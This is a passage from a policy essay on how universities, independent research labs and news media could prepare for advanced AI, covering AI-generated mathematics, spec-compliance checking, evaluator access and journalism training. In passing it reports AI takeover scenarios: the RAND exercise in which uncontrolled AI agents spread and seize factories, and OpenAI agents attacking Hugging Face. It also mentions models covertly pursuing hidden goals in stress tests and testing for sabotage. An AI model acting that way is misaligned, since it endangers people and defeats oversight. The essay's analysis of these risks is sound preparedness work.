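Companies choose which test results to publish, so outsiders need tests that are run the same way on every model. In 2022, researchers at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which ran a common set of tests on 30 models from different developers. Before that, the average model had undergone fewer than a fifth of the project's core tests, and some prominent models had no tests in common.

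Universities could also run tests that no company has much reason to pay for. A good one would check how models handle applicants who fit none of a pension office's categories, a problem that worries Farrell and Shalizi. Law and social policy departments could collect several hundred difficult cases that tribunals have already decided, keep some of them secret, and test every new model on them. Officials would then know something about a model's mistakes before buying it. But academics can only test the models that companies let them use, so they can't test the most capable ones until release.

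### Training the people who will check AI's work

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a committee in January 2026 to examine how AI was changing teaching and research training. Its August report, MIT (2026), finds that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written undergraduate assignment. In an autumn 2025 survey, more than two-thirds of the students who responded expected AI to be important in their careers, but only 25 percent thought MIT was preparing them adequately to use it.

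The committee wants instructors to reconsider what students need to know, and to rely more on oral exams, portfolios and conversations about work done outside class. Students would state in every thesis how they used AI. Each school or department would appoint someone to plan its response, and a permanent committee would follow changes in AI and revise MIT's policies. Most of these measures respond to the AI that students already have, though the permanent committee could prepare MIT for more capable systems.

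The report's warning about research apprenticeships matters outside universities too. At MIT, 93 percent of undergraduates take part in a programme that lets them do research with faculty. Some instructors told the committee they were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates. That may be sensible for one professor with a tight budget. But if most professors do it, fewer people will learn how researchers form questions and catch mistakes, and in the 2030s regulators and hospitals will struggle to hire anyone who can tell when an AI's analysis is wrong. No single professor bears the consequences of that shortage, so the university or the research funder has to prevent it. MIT argues that the programme's inefficiencies are part of its purpose, which is to educate students.

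### Mathematics, a discipline that AI reached early

Mathematicians have already had to deal with AI that does the most prestigious part of their job. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math papers generated by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000.

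One paper proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician who thought a human would have instantly won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for the proof. Human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

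A month later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis by proving a more general version, after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) recounts that the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated only a month before that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere then started writing a version of the proof that people could follow.

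Three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked young mathematicians how AI was affecting them. According to DeepTech, they planned a small questionnaire as the basis for a letter to their department. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered anonymously. Romero (2026) reports the main results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

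| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% say it fell | 9% say it rose |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% feel less | 10% feel more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, and 8 percent had already decided to.

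The 70 percent figure is easy to misread because respondents said only whether their chance of staying had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", not by how much. Someone who went from 90 percent to 85 counts the same as someone who went from 90 to 10. People who were already unhappy may have been more likely to answer, and the three students do not present their sample as representative. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before 6 October, so the survey captured little of the reaction to OpenAI's release or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

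Some established professors have suggested that mathematicians could specialise in digesting AI's proofs, finding the ideas in them and explaining them to others. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. Some doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to do this for long, or that it would remain work for humans rather than AI. Respondents more often mentioned understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty as reasons for choosing mathematics than solving problems. An explanation of someone else's proof can help people understand it, but perhaps not in the same way as finding the proof themselves.

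AI is also making mathematicians more secretive. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and they agreed to tackle it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed a complete proof written by AI. Some respondents no longer discuss unfinished work at conferences or list ideas for future research at the end of a paper. Sharing ideas in these ways let strangers build on one another's work, and a department could lose that benefit even if all its students stayed.

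Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived. To a mathematician, superintelligence looks closer than ever, if it has not already arrived. Lin notes that many scientists in other fields, especially experimentalists, feel very differently. He compares them to the mathematicians who saw no need to change careers when a machine beat the best human Go players in 2016. Lin also recalls that the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. No country used one in war in that time, so confidence alone is a poor reason to trust a forecast about technology.

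### What could have been ready a year earlier

A department that wanted to be ready in autumn 2025 could have started with a short annual survey of its graduate students, without having to predict which theorems AI would prove. Graduate students doubted their prospects before AI could prove anything, so without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can say how much of the 70 percent is new.

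Mathematicians could also have prepared formal statements of more problems in advance. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person has to check that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Specialists could have written and agreed on formal statements for a few hundred well-known problems. These statements would have been useful whether a person or a machine solved the problems.

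Hiring rules take longer to change. According to DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann observed that being first to prove a theorem was still central to hiring and promotion at the end of August 2026. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose giving more weight to talks, discussion, oral exams, mentoring and joint work, because a paper no longer reliably shows what its author can do. The proposal is dated 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release. Departments that had agreed on a similar change a year earlier could have told their students what to work on. More than half of the survey's respondents gave their own department a failing mark for its response to AI.

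One preparation arrived just in time. On 29 September, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, published recommendations for how companies should release mathematical results. A week later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* acknowledged using the advice and set out procedures for revising and citing the papers. But Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. With another year, the group might have negotiated for more.

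Tao's estimate suggests that few people would have supported a plan that assumed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The survey, the formal statements and the hiring rules would have cost little money, even if AI progress had stalled. Guaranteeing every young mathematician several years' pay would have been expensive, and it is hard to see who would have paid for it based only on a forecast.

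The adjustment is still at an early stage. In December the organisers of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, were asking researchers how the conference should change. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to mathematics, and objects that the usual question of what will happen treats them as spectators. Chemists and historians could decide this for their own subjects and would have more time to do it, since a computer cannot check an experiment or an archive as it checks a proof.

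### Slow committees and narrow careers

Universities can produce reports fairly quickly, but changing what students learn takes longer. MIT's AI committee took seven months from its appointment to its final report. A separate MIT task force on the undergraduate programme started work in February 2024 and published its *Task Force on the Undergraduate Academic Program Draft Proposal* (2026) two years later. According to the draft, MIT last substantially changed its core science curriculum in 1965. After the final report, MIT's *Final report and next steps* announced another steering group.

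Instructors told the AI committee that even small changes to course requirements take a long time to approve. The committee called for letting departments experiment without "fixed, multi-committee, year-long review processes", according to Higher Ed Dive. If a department designs a new degree now, spends a year getting it approved, and admits its first students in autumn 2028, those students will graduate in 2032. Speeding up approval would save perhaps a year, so universities also need short courses for people who already work in courts, ministries and hospitals.

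Hiring and promotion also discourage this work, because departments usually judge candidates by their papers in the department's own field. A young statistician who spends two years working with lawyers to speed up drug trials may produce a draft regulation that helps patients, but too few statistics papers to get tenure. Munger (2026) complains in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that a bad study that goes viral still counts towards tenure, and that peer review is breaking down under the number of submissions. AI makes papers easier to produce, so it could worsen both problems unless universities change what they reward.

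Professors who already have tenure can take such risks, and they could lead mixed teams in which younger members receive credit for tools and draft rules. The departments that employ them would have to agree, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shows what can happen when departments don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and its researchers worked on superintelligence long before most universities took an interest. The institute brought together philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, but it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy.

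The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its final report, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In the report, Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, accepted part of the blame because the institute had invested too little in university politics and in a stable relationship with the faculty. This is only one side of the dispute, but it suggests that an influential research group can lose its place in a university while donors are still interested, and that anyone founding a similar centre should settle in writing who controls its hiring and money.

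### Who pays for the computing

Academics who study AI mostly depend on companies for the AI systems they study. Subscriptions are the cheapest form of this dependence. About 17 percent of the young mathematicians in the survey paid $200 a month for OpenAI's top plan, often from modest stipends and mainly because they feared falling behind. MIT gives each member $30 a month of credit on a platform that offers models from several companies. By Leech and colleagues' cost estimates, one of OpenAI's October results would use up between three months and almost three years of that credit.

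Chinese universities have been more generous. Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026) reports that the University of Science and Technology of China offers every student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Leech and colleagues think each October result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so one student's daily allowance would contain enough tokens for at least five such results. But the student could not reproduce them, because the model that found them was an OpenAI model that was not available to the public.

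DeepTech lists offers of help from AI companies: a $15 million programme of grants and computing for mathematics, run by the Simons Foundation with OpenAI and Anthropic; free Claude credit for scientists; and an OpenAI scheme to give up to 200,000 researchers free access. One academic commented that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year research posts, and that much of the money would go towards checking AI's output, which helps the companies.

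Free access to a company's models is mostly a benefit for historians and chemists, but it is more awkward for researchers who look for faults in those models, because the company can end the offer or attach conditions. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the research, as it did in June when Anthropic disabled its two best models for every customer. MIT advises against committing to any one company and wants to run more open models on its own machines, but notes that the largest need very large clusters of chips. Universities could buy such clusters together, as physicists share particle accelerators. They could then study how models learn and fail, though probably with models less capable than the companies' best.

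### Survival by reinvention

Munger, a political scientist, is confident that universities will survive advanced AI, though many people in the technology industry consider them hopelessly broken. Munger cites a working paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser, *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millennium?*, which argues that universities survive by reinventing themselves. Oxford, for example, has taught students since the 11th century but now has very little in common with the institution that began there.

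Munger also thinks universities' slowness is useful. Companies plan for the next quarter and politicians for the next election, while academics have measured democracy, economic growth and voters' opinions in the same way for decades. Governments can collect such data too, but they can manipulate it or stop funding it. Munger expects people to depend more on slow institutions as AI speeds up other parts of society.

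Long-run measurement is probably the preparation that suits universities best. Sociologists studying how AI affects trust in courts or the time a junior doctor takes to become good at the job need data from before the change. If nobody collects it now, more capable AI won't be able to recover it later. The work needs patience and stable funding more than computing power or access to secret models.

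The historical argument is weaker on other questions. Cutler and Glaeser ask about the universities that survived, and a university that reinvents itself over a century could still adapt too slowly for a decade of rapid change. A university's survival also doesn't protect the work done inside it. Oxford is about 900 years old, but its Future of Humanity Institute closed after 19 years.

Munger does not expect the reinvention to happen by itself. Academics accept lower pay partly for the independence that tenure gives them, so they tend to resist whatever administrators or technology companies try to impose. Munger sees a real risk that many social scientists will try to ban AI from research altogether unless academics reform their research practices within the next few years. They would then have little first-hand experience to draw on if a government asked them how to live with AI.

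## What independent research labs could prepare

Independent research labs don't have to redesign degrees or satisfy tenure committees, so a few people can start a project within weeks. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes eight. Some sound remote, such as an institute for space governance or a broker that makes deals with misaligned AI systems. Others would improve AI's judgement about strategy and philosophy, test models for sabotage and hidden loyalties, or help people reason and negotiate. A few need little new technology, such as an organisation that checks whether AI models follow their makers' published rules, a tool that tracks how reliable public figures are, and a coalition of AI researchers.

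### Checking models against their makers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a model specification, or spec, describing how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that traits such as honesty and obedience in AI will matter a great deal to society, and a company publicly commits to such traits in its spec.

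Outsiders can read a company's model spec, but they cannot easily tell whether the model follows it. Alan Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that companies publish no clear test for some of the behaviour they promise. Tests can also miss problems that appear only in very long conversations, and users may not notice that they are being manipulated. If the public complains, a company could rewrite the spec without changing the model. Forethought therefore wants an independent body to review specs and compare them with how models behave in realistic conditions, such as long conversations with real people.

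*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tried an automated version on 16 models from six companies. It divided rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used a language model to write prompts testing each one. A model then judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own answers, because a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when its maker's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent.

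These figures don't show which company keeps its promises best. Each model was tested against different rules, and Google's rules came from a 2022 research system called Sparrow and may not apply to its current models. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, so the failure rate in everyday use could be much lower.

Automated judges make mistakes too. OpenAI told models in its spec to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations. A checking body would need doctors and lawyers who can tell a bad answer from a badly written rule. It could start with a few dozen high-stakes rules from one spec, have experts write and grade the test cases, and use their grades to measure how often an automated judge is right.

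If the project fails, it will most likely be because companies respond to bad scores by promising less. Chan warns that pressure to show compliance could lead them to make specs vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A rule to balance two principles is very hard to break, unlike a rule against producing certain content, which is easy to check. The checking body could discourage this by publishing the number of testable promises in each spec next to its score. Even a perfect score would not rule out a hidden loyalty, because no company would mention one in its spec.

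The project would be succeeding if a company corrected a model after a bad result and the improvement held up on new prompts the company had not seen. Better specs would also be a good sign, though it is hard to know who deserves the credit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic for publishing only a constitution from May 2023, with no commitment to share updates. Anthropic published a new constitution two months later, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

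### Keeping score of public figures

Forecasts about AI influence budgets and laws, yet commentators who make bold, wrong predictions can usually move on to new ones. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that collects a public figure's past statements and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. The software would check each statement against primary sources or later events, then rate the person separately on each type. Readers could see how it reached a rating, and might learn that someone is reliable about computer chips but overpromises about medicine. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is affordable if many readers use the result.

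Vague statements are a harder problem than the cost. Suppose a commentator predicted AGI by the end of 2026. Forethought would average the result over the plausible meanings. If the software gives three definitions of AGI weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and only the third has been met by then, the prediction scores 0.2. Someone has to choose those weights, and the commentator's supporters would choose different ones. Publishing the method and letting readers adjust it would make the choice visible, though people would still disagree about the weights.

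Counting only right and wrong predictions would also be unfair. Terence Tao's estimate that people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050 was wrong by 24 years, but a mathematician who refused to give a date does not deserve a better rating for it. A good tracker would compare people who answered the same question and give credit for stating how confident they were. Forethought notes that ratings might encourage people to say only boring things or delete old statements, and suggests recording who does either.

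The first step is to build a tool that automatically fact-checks single statements and improve it until careful reviewers find it reliable. The developers would also study what stops people from using existing fact-checking sites. They could then try the tool on a small, highly interested audience, such as people who follow technology commentators closely or investors who trade on what companies say. Investors might pay well, but they would probably want to keep the ratings private, and the public would benefit only if everyone could see them.

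The tool is more likely to fail because people ignore it than because the software doesn't work. Public figures with poor ratings have an incentive to call it biased, sue its makers or support a rival. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from public figures becoming more careful, so the number of users is a poor measure of success. A better test would compare rated commentators with similar unrated ones, to see whether the rated group began giving dates and probabilities for their forecasts and was right more often.

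### A coalition of AI researchers

AI companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace. Forethought thinks that these employees often care more about the public good than their leaders do, but that they have made no serious effort to act together. A researcher who resigns alone over a safety problem loses a job and may change nothing, but a company could hardly ignore 200 researchers threatening to resign.

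Forethought describes in more detail the researchers' union that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested. Its members would pledge to respect a few uncontroversial red lines. For example, they might join a government AI project only if the AI's spec required it to respect US law and refuse to help with blatant attempts to seize power, and if others could verify this. Members could boycott a company that crossed a line on safety or security. The union would also advise whistleblowers and handle sensitive information. Forethought suggests that separate individual pledges could avoid trouble with competition law, though a lawyer would need to confirm this before anyone signed.

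The founders would start by studying groups such as the Tech Workers Coalition and recruiting a few influential researchers. Others may hesitate to sign a pledge early, when the risk to their careers is highest. It would help if the pledge took effect only after, say, 300 people had signed, because nobody would have to act first.

Forethought warns that the coalition could backfire or lose its purpose by taking on too many causes. Researchers who agree about coups may disagree about immigration or military contracts, and each new position would drive some members away. A boycott could also leave a dangerous project to people who worry less about the danger. To reduce that risk, members could refuse a particular task but keep their jobs so they can still see what is happening.

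The coalition's success would be hard to observe because a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. The clearest evidence would be a company writing one of the red lines into its policies or government contracts after members asked it to. The coalition would have failed if it gained thousands of members but no company changed anything.

### Planning for a crisis

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has long advised the US government, concentrates on what officials would need in an emergency. Its *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk appears. Disease surveillance is a good example because it would also detect natural outbreaks. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants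 gave surveillance and early warning the highest priority.

Even "no regret" preparations use money that could pay for something else. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can benefit even a country that mainly wants to win the AI race. Suppose one country gains 100 from AI but loses 50 to accidents and misuse, while a slower and more careful country gains 80 and loses 20. The careful country comes out ahead, by 60 to 50. If the losses were only 5 and 2, the faster country would be ahead by 95 to 78, so the argument is strongest if serious incidents become common.

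RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also studies how to respond when prevention fails. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to rely mainly on laws passed in advance. They expect policy to change through particular crises, and want officials to have plans ready. Starting in spring 2025, they ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times with different players to find out what those plans should contain.

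In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, they learned that a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

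The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw little chance of doing both, so they asked for a way to identify the source of an AI attack quickly. They also did not know which machines the government could shut down, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles, and participants in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

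The players used "no regret" for steps, such as strengthening the defences of power grids and isolating data centres that might be compromised, that made sense whoever was attacking. Stronger defences would be useful even without an attack, but isolating a data centre would then be an expensive mistake, so it belongs in a crisis plan rather than among the investments to make now.

The exercise is better at finding gaps than at predicting what a government would do. Its designers hid the attacker's identity, so players predictably wanted to know it. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, 11 of them in the same run, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But the players' uncertainty about shutdowns raises questions that someone can answer now: who may order a company to stop its driverless cars, how quickly the company could do it, and whether the command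 would work if an attacker controlled the software. The answers would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar difficulties in exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Players lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, a delay that a threshold agreed in advance would have avoided. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the company's account of the risk.

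### Testing models that companies have not released

Independent evaluators could give governments a second opinion, but only if companies let them examine the models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain it to see what it could do.

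A dangerous answer may be rare, so an evaluator who can see only a model's answers may have to ask the same question thousands of times to get it once. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, the evaluator can find out that the answer is possible after far fewer attempts. Retraining the model can show whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has merely learned to refuse.

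Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update and grey-box access for a model with a large jump in ability, while white-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. They also want companies to give evaluators more information, including internal test results and details of safeguards.

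Companies have good reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or a method for getting round a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of what each visitor opened, and secure rooms for reading documents. These precautions would take staff time, and some tools that would let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for large systems.

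*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that access still depends on what each developer allows. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators offices and badges, which could solve the problem of limited time. Evaluators would also need permission to publish unfavorable findings, and access to models still in training, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not finished training.

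### What the Anthropic Institute can see

An AI company can study its own models without asking anyone for access. In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, led by company co-founder Jack Clark, to tell the public what the company learns about AI's effects. The Institute combines teams that look for dangerous abilities in models, study how people use them and track their effects on jobs. Anthropic promised candid reports based on information that only the builders of the most capable systems have.

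The institute can see how people use Claude at work before any change appears in official employment figures, and how much faster Anthropic's own researchers work with each new model. In its research agenda, Anthropic (2026) promises to publish more detailed data on both, and asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test company leaders, boards and governments. RAND can invite officials to such an exercise, but Anthropic could run one with its own decision-makers, using real figures on the speed of its research.

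Independent labs have less to gain than Anthropic's institute from what the research finds. If the institute found that Claude was destroying jobs, publishing the finding could hurt Anthropic's sales or bring new regulation. Alarming results can also advertise a powerful product, so a warning from the company may also serve its interests. Anthropic announced the institute together with a larger public policy team and its first office in Washington. It did not guarantee the institute the right to publish over management's objections, and readers cannot tell what a company has left out.

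Even honest outside researchers can be wrong if the best evidence is inside the company. Anthropic could make its reports easier to believe by publishing a fixed list of figures on fixed dates, so that any missing figure would be obvious. Outsiders with access to the underlying data would choose the definitions. This would work best if enough experts stayed outside to check the results, which is harder when companies recruit them. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, took leave from the University of Virginia to study AI's economic effects at Anthropic.

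### Few donors and little power

Labs that are independent of AI companies often depend on a few rich people. When Forethought made an early appeal for funds, it had enough money to last until about March 2026, all of it from two wealthy donors. It wanted another $1 million to $2 million, partly to reduce that dependence. Smith and colleagues name eight philanthropic funders of RAND's work on AGI, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. RAND gives its donors no say over findings, but donors still affect which questions researchers study. For example, a donor might fund exercises about rogue AI but not a study of warehouse workers.

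AI companies could pay instead, but that would create a different conflict of interest. Anthropic has committed some of its shares to a public benefit fund. If an evaluator relied on grants from such a fund, a report that lowered Anthropic's share price could also reduce the evaluator's own funding. The evaluator would be freer to publish unwelcome results if it had several donors with different views and could survive losing any one of them.

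Small organisations also have little power to carry out their plans. Forethought is working on only two of its eight projects, character evaluation and space governance, and its space fellowship has three full-time scholars for six months. Forethought tries to find specific people to carry out its other ideas, according to its *Research on how to navigate the transition*. RAND has far more contact with officials, but it cannot install an off switch in a robot or order a power company to buy a backup system.

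Customers and insurers have some power over AI companies that researchers lack. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that major buyers, investors and insurers include safety in their conditions. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model until an independent body had checked the model against its spec, and an insurer could charge more to cover a company that kept evaluators out. Researchers would still have to design tests that buyers understand and trust. Buyers would have no say over a model that a company used only internally, so governments would have to require access to those models by law.

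## What news media could prepare

A law giving outside evaluators access to companies' internal models would need public support, and most voters will hear about these models only from reporters. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 on the journalism site Nieman Lab, Hashim feared that journalists were making the same mistake with AGI that they had made with climate change.

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that people were warming the planet and that the results could be catastrophic. Hashim argues that reporters then spent decades giving equal weight to both sides, so the public and politicians took the problem less seriously than they should have. Hashim says that, at the time of writing, most journalists rolled their eyes at talk of AGI, although many people at AI companies expected to build it within two years.

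Hashim wanted newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt and to put far more reporters on AI. Hashim also wanted them to examine what a world with AGI could or should look like, including how the police and armed forces might abuse it. Hashim was grants director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays for reporting on AI, and so was partly asking for more of the work Tarbell funds.

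### What went wrong with climate coverage

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories and sampled roughly every sixth one, 636 in all. In 340 of these, the reporter discussed whether people were causing the warming.

| How the story treated the cause of warming | Share of 340 stories |
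|---|---|
| Only the case for human causes | 6% |
| Both views, with more weight on human causes | 35% |
| Both views about equally | 53% |
| Both views, with more weight on doubts | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff count the equal treatment as bias because it suggested a split among scientists that did not exist. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had concluded that people were contributing to the warming.

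Their yearly figures suggest that the press noticed climate change early. In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of stories emphasised human causes, as scientists did. Equal treatment became common in 1990, after the issue had become political and a small group of sceptics had become regular sources. Government officials had also overtaken scientists as the people reporters quoted most. A plan leaked in 1998 showed that oil companies, trade associations and conservative think tanks intended to spend $600,000 on influencing the media, and to judge their success partly by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. If AI follows the same course, covering it early will not be enough, because the pressure on reporters grows once laws and profits are at stake.

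It is less clear how much damage the equal treatment did. The 2008 Inkstain blog post *Boykoff Revisited* accepts that the newspapers had a problem with false balance but objects that the study mixes what scientists know with what governments should do. Boykoff and Boykoff also criticise the newspapers because 78 percent of stories about responses to warming gave cautious and urgent action similar attention. Scientists can estimate the damage from a given amount of warming, but how much a country should pay to avoid it is a political choice. Another Inkstain post cites surveys in which the US public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, so readers may have been less confused than Hashim supposes.

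The larger problem with the analogy is that AI forecasters have no consensus for reporters to convey. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological progress enormously, while Jones and Tonetti expect only a small gain in economic output by 2040. A reporter who covers both views fairly is describing expert opinion accurately.

Some statements about AI are still matters of fact. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a reporter who balanced that event against someone's doubts about superintelligence would make the mistake that Boykoff and Boykoff describe. When forecasters give a probability, it is better to print it. An 18 percent chance sounds like even odds if the story says "experts disagree", and likely if it says "experts warn".

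By September 2026 few people could still accuse journalists of ignoring advanced AI, and some critics were complaining about the opposite failure. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the press of spreading "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" on behalf of the technology industry. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objected that the choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Improving the coverage now matters more than increasing it.

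### Training reporters

The Tarbell Center trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work for other news organisations. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme that starts with three months of full-time training in AI and journalism, including graded assignments. Fellows then spend nine months as reporters in a newsroom. Past hosts include *CBS News*, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Most fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and city, and senior fellows can earn up to $135,000.

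Tarbell also pays for particular stories and teams. *DEADLINE*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists Tarbell grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting on AI. In October 2026 the centre announced a larger programme that will give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first grants were $250,000 for a team at the US public broadcaster NPR that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose.

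Tarbell and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, also held a one-day workshop in Washington for reporters and researchers. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025), FAR.AI's account of the workshop, summarizes the talks. Helen Toner of Georgetown University explained why experts disagree so much about when AGI will arrive. The economist Anton Korinek argued that earlier technologies created new jobs that only people could do, whereas AGI could do the new jobs too. Rocco Casagrande, speaking on biological weapons, said the near-term danger was AI helping unskilled people copy old weapons, not AI inventing new ones. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI described how models can become misaligned, and how some appear helpful while covertly pursuing other goals.

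A workshop like this could prevent some bad stories. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI emphasised that the covert behaviour appeared in stress tests, which differ from ordinary use, and a reporter who knows this is less likely to write that everyone's chatbot behaves this way. However, two of the speakers worked for companies the journalists were supposed to scrutinise, and none of the talks FAR.AI describes argued against planning around superintelligence. A future workshop could invite someone like O'Sullivan or Farrell to make that argument.

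There is a little evidence that the training works. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, includes a comment by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research. He found that Tarbell's reporters had read the research before calling, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. But he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time. In a better test, scientists would check stories by fellows and by other reporters at the same outlets, without knowing who wrote them.

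Even good training may prepare a newsroom only temporarily. A placement lasts nine months and can be extended by a year, but a fellow who then leaves takes their sources and expertise with them.

### Explaining, investigating and reporting a crisis

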